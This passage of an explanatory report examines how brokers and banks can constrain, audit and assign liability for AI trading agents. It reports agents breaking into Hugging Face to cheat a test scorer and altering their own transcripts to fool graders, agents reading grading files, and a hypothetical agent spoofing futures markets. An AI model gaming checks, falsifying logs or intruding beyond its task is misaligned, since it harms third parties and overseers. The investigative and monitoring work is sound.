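| The agent sells $80 of ROAR at 27% without looking at the news | Accepted, because the broker doesn't know what the agent read |
| A false story makes the agent put off selling | No order to check |
| The agent wrote 80/20 in the mandate by mistake, and the customer signed it | Orders for 80/20 accepted |
| The customer changes the split to 10/90 in the chat | Refused until the customer signs a new mandate |

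A check like this would catch several of the bad orders that a sandbox lets through. It works because the customer gave a definite rule, and it catches fewer bad orders as the rule gets looser. A customer who wants the agent to be able to change the split in response to bad news might sign for anything between 10% and 30% in ROAR. The agent could then sell half of a 20% holding because of a false story, and the order would pass.

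"Solid companies at reasonable prices" is harder still. The customer could sign a list of 50 companies or a maximum price-to-earnings ratio, but an agent could keep to both while fast-rising stocks went from 30% to 45% of its purchases.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it considers prompt injection impossible to prevent. The signed limits are meant to contain the damage when an agent chooses badly, not to prevent manipulation. A sandbox does the same, but the customer can fit the signed limits more closely to one task.

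A valid signature may not be the customer's, because AP2 also allows mandates signed by an agent provider that the checking party trusts. The key in its sample open mandates is labelled "agent-provider-key-1". The provider vouches for the limits by signing, so the broker has to trust that the provider obtained the customer's consent.

Both sides also have to read the fields the same way. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A signature protects the number from changes but doesn't show which unit the customer meant.

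A mandate can still be valid when circumstances have made the order a bad idea. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, a proposed extension of Mastercard's format, give the example of an agent with permission to buy a share whose trading is halted. They want an outside party to observe such conditions and sign a statement about them, which the agent and the receiving company would check before going ahead. A broker already knows whether ROAR is trading, so this might be more useful for news, if someone could sign a statement that a company had confirmed its auditor's resignation. Borthwick and Msebenzi don't propose that use.

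An earlier version of AP2 had a field, "Prompt Playback", that came closer to recording the instruction itself. It contained the agent's understanding of the request in plain language, and the customer signed it with the rest of the mandate. For the 20/80 customer, it could have included the words about looking at the news. Software couldn't have enforced them, but a person reviewing a complaint could have read them. Version 0.2 doesn't list this field in either of its mandates.

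A broker could get most of the benefit without this cryptography. The customer already has a login at Robinhood and could type the 20/80 rule into Robinhood's own app, out of the agent's reach. A signature adds proof that nobody has changed the rule since the customer signed it, and the customer could use the same format at several companies. Those advantages matter more in shopping, where the shop may never have dealt with the customer before.

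### When Robinhood runs the agent

If Robinhood runs the agent itself, as it began to do in September 2026, it gets the customer's own words. Under its employee-test agreement, which may differ from the customer terms, Robinhood uses its records of the agent for compliance monitoring, quality checks, debugging and product improvement.

With those records, Robinhood could tell whether a customer had asked for a dividend rule or needed cash for a car repair. To find a false story or hidden text, it would also need the material the agent had read. The agreement covers "all interactions with the Agent" but doesn't list web pages or outside data among the things Robinhood logs. Testers can also add "skill packs" from other companies, which may contain instructions for the agent. Robinhood approves the packs but doesn't independently verify their contents.

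Anthropic, which ran the model in the test, still receives the prompts and order history, along with the customer's buying power, watchlists, the price paid for each holding and the results of simulated orders. The agent's memory is on both Anthropic's and Robinhood's systems. Their contract bars Anthropic from training its models on the data and requires it to delete the data eventually, but Robinhood says it doesn't control how Anthropic processes the data on its own systems.

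The model also produces its reasoning trace on Anthropic's systems, and the agreement doesn't entitle Robinhood to a copy. In the public version, the customer's choice of model determines which company holds the trace.

Robinhood may have the records without anyone there reading them in time. Under the agreement, testers should not use the chat for formal complaints, because the agent doesn't pass complaints on and Robinhood doesn't monitor prompts for them. A tester who typed "I never asked you to sell ROAR" would create a useful record, but might have to contact support before anyone looked at it.

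### What the customer and the broker give up

All four proposals give the platform more information about the customer. A broker could learn about the car repair from a reason field, and a full trace might include everything the customer had mentioned about debts or illness. A fixed list of reasons, such as "rebalancing", "cash needed" and "news", would reveal less, but the broker would no longer learn which news story had prompted 400 agents to act.

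AP2 protects privacy by showing each company only the limits it needs to check. The signed mandate contains a hash of each limit, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text, and the agent supplies the text only where it is relevant. If a customer has approved 30 shops, the one that makes the sale needn't learn about the other 29. The shop receives the limits on the goods, and the payment companies receive the limits on the payment. In AP2's sample purchase, a pair of sneakers costs $199, and the shop wouldn't have to learn that the customer's limit was $200.

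This separation mostly disappears at a broker, which holds the money, takes the order and would also check the limits. The broker needs the whole 20/80 rule to enforce it.

A customer's rule can be valuable to other traders. Suppose 10,000 customers each start with $200 of ROAR and $800 of HMNI on the same day and sign a rule to rebalance to the original split when ROAR reaches 25% of the account. If HMNI's price doesn't move, ROAR reaches 25% when it has risen by a third, to about $267 per account. Each agent then sells about $53 of ROAR, or $533,000 in total. A trading firm that learned of the rule from the broker could sell its own ROAR just before that point and leave the customers with a lower price. The broker couldn't reveal the rule to such a firm if it had never received it.

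A broker that runs the agent can also influence what the customer trades. Brokers generally earn more when customers trade more, and Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said at the launch that the company wanted to be "the best place in the world for active traders". The DX Terminal Pro group found that agents favoured assets on the short lists they were shown. A broker could therefore increase trading by changing those lists, without altering the customer's instruction.

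Asking for reasons also creates a risk for the broker. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't regard hosting agents as giving financial advice and compares it to customers asking the internet or a friend. That comparison becomes less convincing if Robinhood has a record of a customer saying the money is for next month's rent and the agent then buying risky options. A broker that never asks for the reason can't have ignored it, so some brokers may prefer not to ask, even where a reason field would help their customers.

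Customers may also find it hard to leave an agent that a broker runs. Robinhood's agent builds a memory of the customer's holdings and earlier requests. Testers can view and correct this memory, but the agreement's section on it does not provide for moving it elsewhere. The earlier version of AP2 warned that closed systems of this kind could leave people with agents that work only at certain companies.

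Robinhood's own agent can trade only in its dedicated account at Robinhood, so a customer with two brokers might need two agents, neither of which has access to the other's purchases. For now, customers can avoid this by connecting an outside agent, which can work with accounts at several brokers and detect that the customer already owns a lot of Microsoft at one of them. Robinhood shows the activity of both kinds of agent in its app.

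## What can be reconstructed after something has gone wrong?

A customer may not notice for weeks that an agent has sold their ROAR shares. When they complain, the broker has to work out what happened from whatever records survive. The best public example of such an investigation comes from outside finance. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and the agents' owner both later published their findings.

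### The same events from both sides

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, days after the intrusion. By then the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions and knew how the agents had got in, which credentials they had touched, and that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets. It was also confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. But it didn't know which model the agents ran on, and it didn't name an owner or a motive.

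The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its test systems. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's records therefore contained a clue to the agents' owner, but the two companies made the connection only after comparing what they had found.

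| Question | What Hugging Face reported on 16 July | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Thousands of actions in its systems, with access to some datasets and credentials | About 700 agents took part and coordinated through a shared message board |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mostly an unreleased research model, with some agents on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Whose agents? | Unknown | OpenAI's |
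| What had someone told them to do? | Unknown | Attack a test program through one specified flaw |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Not stated | Apparently to cheat on the test |

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. By then the company knew about the test, and it inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions. This was a reasonable guess, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with this test or a similar one. The timeline also relied on some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face had recovered from an outside computer they had used and matched with its own logs.

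People who could read the agents' messages and reasoning traces came to a somewhat different conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days that Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

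Many of these agents had a task that was impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already found another way to produce the answer the test asked for, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. An agent with either motive would have looked for the same datasets, so Hugging Face couldn't have determined the motive from what the agents accessed.

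OpenAI had the same kind of records, and its report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts agree that the agents were cheating but differ on what they hoped to gain from this break-in. With hundreds of agents involved, there may have been more than one motive.

A broker usually starts with a better idea of who is responsible than Hugging Face had, because an access token links each order to a customer. But it is in much the same position as Hugging Face when it tries to work out the reason for an order such as the ROAR sale, because someone else holds the text that would help explain it.

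### Why having the records isn't enough

OpenAI, which ran the agents, had warnings well before the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted it to unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to an earlier run of the same test and found that agents were using a software storage service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the service unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some of the weaknesses, but its incident responders didn't realise how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

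The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI connected them with the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning throughout, so a lack of information didn't cause the delay. A broker that demanded every customer's chat could have the same problem if nobody read the chats until a customer complained.

The transcripts were also unreliable in places, because some agents expected a scorer to read them and looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations they noticed were small, obvious experiments, but they point out that more careful ones would have been harder to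 find. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate these times. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they spent about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

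They also couldn't question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers. Without the model, no one can run the agent again with and without a suspicious text, even if they have a complete transcript.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Hugging Face and OpenAI found the connection between their investigations partly by luck. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic method for agents that use a hosted model. The affected party knows what the agent did, and the model provider knows which account paid for the model. The method puts a distinctive signal, which both parties can recognise, in text the agent will read.

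Suppose a bank suspects that an agent has logged in with a customer's password. The bank, or an authorised investigator acting for it, would go through these steps:

1. It adds a random code, such as "7QX4-M92T", to a page the agent is about to read. The agent application sends the page's text to the model, so the code enters the provider's log.
2. It notes when the agent loaded the page and sends the code to each participating provider, along with a short period around that time.
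3. Each provider searches the text its models received in that period, without showing the bank any unrelated conversations.
4. The provider that finds the code identifies the session and its account. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or release the details through a legal process.

A random code works well as long as the agent passes it on unchanged. Chocron and colleagues placed codes in conversations and in a test server's responses, and they recovered every code that reached the model. Codes on web pages sometimes got lost before reaching the model, for example when a program summarised the page first. Visible text survived better than hidden text or technical information about the page.

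Someone who wants to avoid detection can have a program rewrite everything before it reaches the hosted model, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals that depend on the meaning or style of a text, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. None of these is unique, so the investigator secretly picks a combination at random. Write K for the chosen signals and F for all the signals that the provider's software detects in a session. The session counts as a match if

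|F ∩ K| ≥ m,

which means that it contains at least m of the chosen signals.

The tests used artificial conversations, real web pages and an agent that attempted hacking challenges. Each marked text had five signals. In the first attack in the table, the attacker rephrased everything without knowing which signals existed. In the second, the attacker had the full list of possible signals and tried to rewrite each one it found, but didn't know which five the investigator had chosen.

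| Setting | Signals required | Found without evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting works well against conversations because each signal appears in only one or two places in a short message, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. But in a test with nine signals per conversation, the rewriting also removed 27% of the numbers and 28% of the names from the messages. A trading agent could hardly work if it lost a quarter of the prices and amounts it needed.

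Even a low rate of false matches can leave an investigator with many conversations to check. If 10,000 conversations are active in the chosen period, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches along with the right one. Chocron and colleagues cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, by requiring six of nine signals, but then found only 79% of the marked conversations. An investigator could instead repeat the search later with a new combination of signals. If false matches in the two searches were independent, only about two of the 10,000 conversations would match by chance both times (10,000 × 0.015²). The actual number would probably be higher, because a conversation that contains many common signals is likely to match again.

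The detection rates for web pages and hacking challenges may also be overstated, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the software more text to work with.

The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model, so it can't trace someone who runs an open model at home. The provider has to keep its logs long enough, link them to accounts, and agree to search them honestly. The investigator also has to reach the agent while it is still active and know when it read the signal. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

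Searching for exact text has worked in a real investigation. OpenAI found 1,196 of the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues by searching for a short string that agents used when they accessed the message board.

For an agent connected through MCP, a broker may not need to plant a signal. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough text can serve as one if it is unique in the period searched. Brokers normally give each order a reference number. If Robinhood returned one when the agent sold ROAR, and the application passed it to the model, the same number should appear in the provider's log, in the session that contains the customer's instruction. Robinhood already knows the customer's name, but the number would show which of the customer's chats led to the sale.

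### What happened on the customer's own computer

Even the full chat can omit much of what an agent did. Suppose the 20/80 customer's agent writes a program, rebalance.py, and runs it. The agent's log may record only that the program ran and reported success, and Robinhood would have a record of two orders. Neither record would show whether the program took its prices from an unreliable website or sent a file of passwords to a stranger.

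*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that would record this activity. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and records network traffic and system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Because it monitors every program the agent starts, it would list the files that rebalance.py opened and the websites it contacted. It doesn't depend on the agent to report any of this, which is useful when the agent's own log is misleading, or when the model provider encrypts the reasoning and leaves the log with actions but no explanation.

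Bühler and colleagues had agents attempt 77 tasks, three times with each model, and looked at tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests of the result. In 18% of these cases, the agent had done something unrelated to the task. In 7% it had read the files used to grade its work, and in 17% it had ignored the developers' guidance. A check of the final result would have missed all of this. The equivalent in trading would be an agent that ordered the right number of ROAR shares without looking at the news it was supposed to read.

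AgentSpy can also raise an alarm when an agent does something forbidden, such as reading a private key. Its general rules detected four of the five kinds of attack in the tests and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The monitoring didn't measurably slow the agents.

A recording of this kind could show that the agent opened a web page about ROAR, but not whether the page led it to sell. The customer also has to set up the recording before anything goes wrong, and can't do so for an agent that runs on an AI company's servers. Few retail customers are likely to do this for a $2,000 account.

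### Which records a disputed trade would need

Suppose the customer complains that they never asked the agent to sell ROAR. The table lists the records that could help explain the sale if an outside agent connected through MCP made it. The OpenAI retention periods are its 2025 defaults and may have changed.

| Record | What it could settle | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order, with its time, amount and token | What the agent asked the broker to do | Broker | At least three years under American rules |
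| Balances, prices and previews the agent fetched | Whether it had correct account data | Broker, if it logs its answers; agent application | Depends on each company |
| Permissions, limits and approvals on the broker's screen | Whether the customer had allowed such an order there | Broker | Depends on the broker |
| The instruction, later changes and approvals in the chat | Whether the customer asked for the sale | Customer, through the agent application; model provider | In ChatGPT, normally until the customer deletes the chat |
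| The full text sent to the model, including memory and summaries | Whether a condition had been lost or a note was false | Agent application; model provider | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs for developers |
| Web pages as the agent read them | Whether it read a false story or hidden text | Agent application, if it saves them; model provider, for the parts it received | The page itself can change at any time |
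| The reasoning trace | How the model explained the sale to itself | Model provider; the customer often has only a summary | Depends on the provider |
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether someone can rerun the decision | Agent application and model provider | A rerun is possible only while the model is available |
| Files, programs and connections on the customer's computer | What the agent's own programs did | Nobody, unless the customer recorded them | As long as the customer keeps the recording |

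The full text sent to the model and the web pages the agent read would help most in investigating a false story or a hidden instruction, but they are among the first records to disappear. The faster version of the drift test described earlier takes 28 trading days, or more than five weeks, to raise an alarm. By then, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted those for the first trades after the change. The broker would still have every order, but if the customer's script hadn't saved the text it sent to the model, nobody could check whether a summary had dropped the customer's condition. A customer who suspects a problem should therefore immediately save the whole chat, including the tool calls and their times, and ask the model provider to keep its copy.

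The broker might reasonably doubt a chat that the customer supplies, because the customer has an interest in the outcome and could have edited the chat. The broker can check part of it against its own records. If the chat shows the agent fetching a ROAR quote at 10:02 and placing the order at 10:03, the broker should have records of both calls, with the same parameters and similar times. A match would make it likely that the chat belongs to this sale. But the customer's original instruction never reached the broker, so the customer could change "sell ROAR if it drops off the list" to "never sell ROAR" and the chat would still match the broker's records. Only a copy from the model provider, or from an agent application that the customer doesn't control, would reveal the change.

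When Robinhood runs the agent itself, it has both the prompts and the orders, so the company the customer is complaining about holds the main evidence about the sale. The customer could take screenshots of the conversation, but would depend on Robinhood or the model provider for the full text the model received.

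## Who is answerable for what the platform cannot see?

Suppose a customer asks for $80 of ROAR, the agent orders $800, and the share price falls 10% before anyone notices. The customer has lost $80 instead of $8. A complete record of the mistake does not undo the extra $72 loss, and under most platforms' terms the customer bears it.

### What customers agree to

Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours." It also classes the agent's account as self-directed, the ordinary kind for people who choose their own investments. The label matters because an American broker has a duty to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, but not when it only carries out the customer's order.

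Customers also accept "all risk" for the agent's trades. A broker and a customer can agree which of them pays for a loss, but not whom a prosecutor may charge or whether the broker has met its own legal duties. According to a law-firm article on LexBlog, the term suggests that customers are answerable for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI, but that would go too far.

In its February terms for tools that connect to customers' accounts, eToro (2026) makes the customer's liability "absolute and unconditional". That liability covers losses from a tool that malfunctions or acts against the customer's intent, even if eToro developed it. Customers must make sure their agents' prompts comply with market-abuse law, and must build in their own limits on how often an agent can trade. eToro may review an agent's behaviour but accepts no duty to do so beyond what the law requires.

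The company behind these terms has no licence to provide financial services, but the trading account is with a regulated eToro company. eToro says in its risk notice that no compensation scheme or financial ombudsman in any jurisdiction covers losses from an agent. This changes little for compensation schemes, which mainly pay out when a firm fails and don't refund bad trades. But an ombudsman applies its own rules on which complaints it can hear. If the regulated company accepted an order after the customer had cancelled the agent's key, the complaint would be about that company's conduct as well as the agent's.

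Banks have adopted similar terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article, adds that customers answer even for acts that exceed the agent's mandate, and that the bank neither checks the agent's authority nor monitors its transactions.

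Under JPMorgan Chase's new agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, according to National Law Review. It gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, but Durva More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that the agreement took effect on 27 October. Both dates could be right if Chase published the agreement in October and gave existing customers until January. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, described the result as "a liability transfer".

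| Company | Who answers for the agent's mistakes | The company's own role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer, who assumes all risk | Doesn't supervise or monitor outside agents | Robinhood |
| eToro | The customer, without exception | May review agents, with no duty to unless the law requires it | eToro |
| Wells Fargo | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its mandate | Doesn't check the agent's authority | Realtid |
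| JPMorgan Chase | The customer | Forbids agents to use the customer's login, but treats their instructions as the customer's | National Law Review |
| Citi | The customer, even if the tool leaks the login or someone hacks it | Forbids agents to log in | Realtid |

PNC and Citizens have followed Citi, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI tools. Shops are making similar changes. Target now treats purchases by an agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

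### Proving that the agent was told to stop

Wells Fargo also expects customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. They remain liable until the bank has heard from them. A spokesperson explained that the bank can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems.

The idea that customers answer for people they let into their accounts is older than AI agents. Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers were responsible for a human delegate's transactions, including those they "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. But a delegate has a separate username, and the bank offers tools to limit or remove the delegate's access. An agent that uses the customer's password has no separate username and no such controls, so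 if the customer withdraws its permission in the AI application, it may still have a working password.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on. The customer's safest course is to change the password and notify the bank at once.

A customer with proof may also find it hard to challenge the bank's own records. In the March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), the bank's records of a customer's instructions are "binding and conclusive" unless they contain an obvious error. If an agent sends $800 instead of $80, the bank's record of $800 is accurate, so that exception would not apply.

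### When the law overrides the contract

Federal law gives American bank customers some rights that they cannot waive by contract. *The Smallest Regulations Can Make a Big Difference* (Dayen, 2021) describes those in Regulation E, the rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else makes it without "actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit. A customer who reports the problem within two business days normally loses at most $50. After that, the limit is generally $500 if the customer reports the transfer within 60 days. In court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer.

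Regulation E also has an exception that greatly helps the banks. If a customer gives someone a card or password, transfers by that person don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this holds even when the person exceeds the customer's permission, for example when a relative allowed to withdraw $80 takes $800.

It isn't clear how the rule applies to an AI agent, because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the transfer, or that the customer gave the password to the AI company. Under either argument, the customer would probably bear the loss from an ordinary mistake. The following table applies the rule to several cases, but courts haven't yet settled how it works for agents.

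| What happens at the bank | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $800 when the customer asked for $80 | The customer bears the loss |
| The customer stops the agent in the AI application but doesn't tell the bank, and it makes another payment | The customer bears the loss |
| The agent makes another payment after the customer has told the bank to stop it | The bank bears most or all of the loss |
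| A fake agent tricks the customer into giving it the password | The bank bears most of the loss |
| A thief steals the password from the AI company and uses it | The bank bears most of the loss |
| Hidden text makes a genuine agent pay a stranger | Unclear |

The fake agent is in the table because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, said in 2021 guidance that when a fraudster tricks a customer into sharing their details, the fraudster's transfers are unauthorised. Transfers made with a stolen password should be treated similarly, since the customer never gave the password to the thief, and the commentary doesn't let a bank increase a customer's liability for carelessness. Citi's term on hacked tools may therefore protect the bank less than its wording suggests. Wells Fargo would also have difficulty refusing a refund just because a customer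 who had told it to stop the agent hadn't saved proof of doing so in the AI application.

The hardest case is when a thief uses hidden text to make a customer's agent transfer money. The customer chose a genuine agent and willingly gave it the password, so the bank can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The customer can argue that the thief made the transfer through the agent. The order would look the same to the bank either way, and the rule was written with stolen cards and dishonest relatives in mind.

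Other kinds of payment have their own rules. Federal law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but someone who gave the agent a card and received the sneakers would have trouble calling a $340 charge unauthorised. Wire transfers mostly fall under state law, which can bind a customer to a fraudulent payment if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. In the European Union, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank's record that someone used the customer's login doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented.

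None of this helps the customer recover the extra $72 lost on ROAR. Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. The customer would have to show that the broker had broken its contract or another duty, usually in arbitration rather than court. Wells Fargo warns in its agreement that arbitration may involve less discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from others. That could seriously disadvantage a customer whose best evidence is in a model provider's logs.

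Bank regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification, according to National Law Review. The banks had been discussing the problem for at least a year. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* came out of a meeting in fall 2025 and has a chapter on gaps in existing law. Bank of America is developing procedures for deciding who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account.

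### What American brokers must do anyway

A broker can't use its contract with customers to avoid its duties to regulators. One of the most relevant duties comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or a similar trading system, or give customers that access. These brokers must have controls that check orders before they reach the market.

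The controls have to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also be designed to reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it couldn't meet the rule by telling customers to build limits into their agents.

The rule applies regardless of why an order was sent. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In its first case under the rule, the SEC later fined Knight $12 million for lacking controls that would have stopped the orders.

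A retail agent's orders go through the same controls if they reach an exchange. When a retail broker passes them to another trading firm, that firm may have to apply the controls to any orders it sends on. The duplicate check could help when an agent repeats the $80 sale of ROAR after a broken connection. But an $800 order is ordinary for a broker, and the rule doesn't require anyone to find out that the customer wanted $80. Its main purpose is to protect brokers and markets from large errors.

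FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has a broader supervision rule, Rule 3110. It requires a broker to supervise its staff and others who work under its control, and to have procedures for reviewing its securities transactions. Neither the customer nor the customer's outside agent works for the broker, so the broker doesn't have to supervise the agent's reasoning as it would an employee's. It still has to supervise how its own business handles the agent's orders, and a disclaimer that it doesn't "monitor" agents can't remove that duty.

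In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended, or take so many steps that a firm couldn't easily trace the result. Its suggestions included tracking an agent's actions and decisions, limiting what it can do, and deciding where a person should be involved. The report creates no new rules, and its discussion of agents concerns those that brokers use themselves. Robinhood could follow all of these suggestions for Robinhood Agents. For an outside agent, it could limit the actions and record the orders, but it couldn't track the decisions behind them.

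It is also unclear whether anyone in the chain is acting as an investment adviser, which would bring further duties. LexBlog asks whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool, and expects the SEC to decide case by case through enforcement. It is just as unclear who counts as a broker when a company builds the route that software uses to place orders.

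### European rules stop at the firm's door

The European Union's definition of algorithmic trading fits many AI agents. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides such things as whether and when to place an order, at what price or in what amount, with little or no human involvement. An agent that rebalances a portfolio while the customer sleeps fits the definition. An agent at Scalable Capital probably doesn't, because the customer has to approve each trade.

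The main duties, however, apply to investment firms that trade this way. They must test their algorithms, set trading limits and be able to stop their systems. A retail customer who trades with personal savings isn't an investment firm. Firms that give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue also have duties, but such access means that the client uses the firm's trading code and can control an order's timing to a fraction of a second. Ordinary online brokerage doesn't normally work like this, and neither do the connections that brokers have built for agents. A broker that itself runs the agent is much closer to the firms the rules were written for.

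The requirement to identify algorithms has a similar limit. When an investment firm reports a trade to its regulator, it must name the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. If the client made the decision, the firm leaves that field empty. So if a customer's agent chooses to sell ROAR, the report identifies the customer and doesn't mention the agent. Regulators therefore couldn't use these reports to count how many retail trades came from one model.

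The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026. These briefings help national regulators apply existing law consistently. They can't impose the duties of an investment firm on a retail customer.

European market-abuse law applies more broadly, to anyone who trades, and requires brokers to have systems to detect suspicious orders and report them to the regulator. Reasonable suspicion is enough, even if the broker doesn't know what the customer told the agent and the chat would later show an innocent explanation. eToro accepts in its terms that it may monitor for "market integrity" but denies that this amounts to supervising a strategy.

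| Rule | Who has to comply | Does it cover a retail customer's outside agent? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Brokers with access to an exchange or similar system | Its orders go through the broker's controls |
| FINRA supervision rule | American brokers | Only the broker's handling of its orders |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Nobody; it is guidance for brokers | Not directly |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or provide direct access | Probably not |
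| EU algorithm identification | Investment firms that report trades | No |
| EU market-abuse law | Anyone who trades, with extra duties for brokers | Yes, through the customer and the broker |

### Spoofing when nobody meant to spoof

In American futures and other commodity markets, an order counts as spoofing only if someone placed it "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Anyone who infers that intent from a pattern of orders assumes that a person planned the pattern.

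Suppose a customer tells an agent to make as much money as possible trading oil futures. The agent finds that its small purchases get better prices when it first offers a large amount for sale and then withdraws the offer. It repeats this 200 times while the customer is at work. Other traders suffer the same harm as if a person had planned it. But the customer has never heard of this tactic, called spoofing, the developer didn't design the agent to do it, and the broker sees only orders and cancellations.

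The case is much simpler if the customer asked for the spoofing. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States, used a computer program. Its programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work as decoys, so the jury could judge his intent from what he had asked for. A customer's chat with an AI agent could provide the same kind of evidence, but the broker doesn't have the chat.

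A rule against reckless conduct could apply to more customers. LexBlog points out that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, has a separate rule against using a manipulative scheme intentionally or recklessly. Someone who lets an agent trade futures for weeks without checking on it might be reckless. But the CFTC said in 2013 that spoofing itself requires more than recklessness. In December 2024 its staff reminded firms that existing law applies to AI, but did not explain how the law's intent requirements would apply to an autonomous system.

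A broker can make such cases easier to resolve by warning the customer. If it writes, "Your agent cancelled 200 large orders just after smaller ones traded," a customer who lets the agent continue can no longer claim ignorance, though the warning doesn't settle who is answerable for the 200 orders already cancelled.

European law avoids much of the problem because orders can count as manipulation if they give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Regulators can therefore impose administrative penalties without proving that anyone planned to deceive. But a customer who gave an honest instruction, such as the one to buy 50 HMNI shares or sell 2,000 but not both, may have to explain a pattern that the agent created.

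### Should the customer pay?

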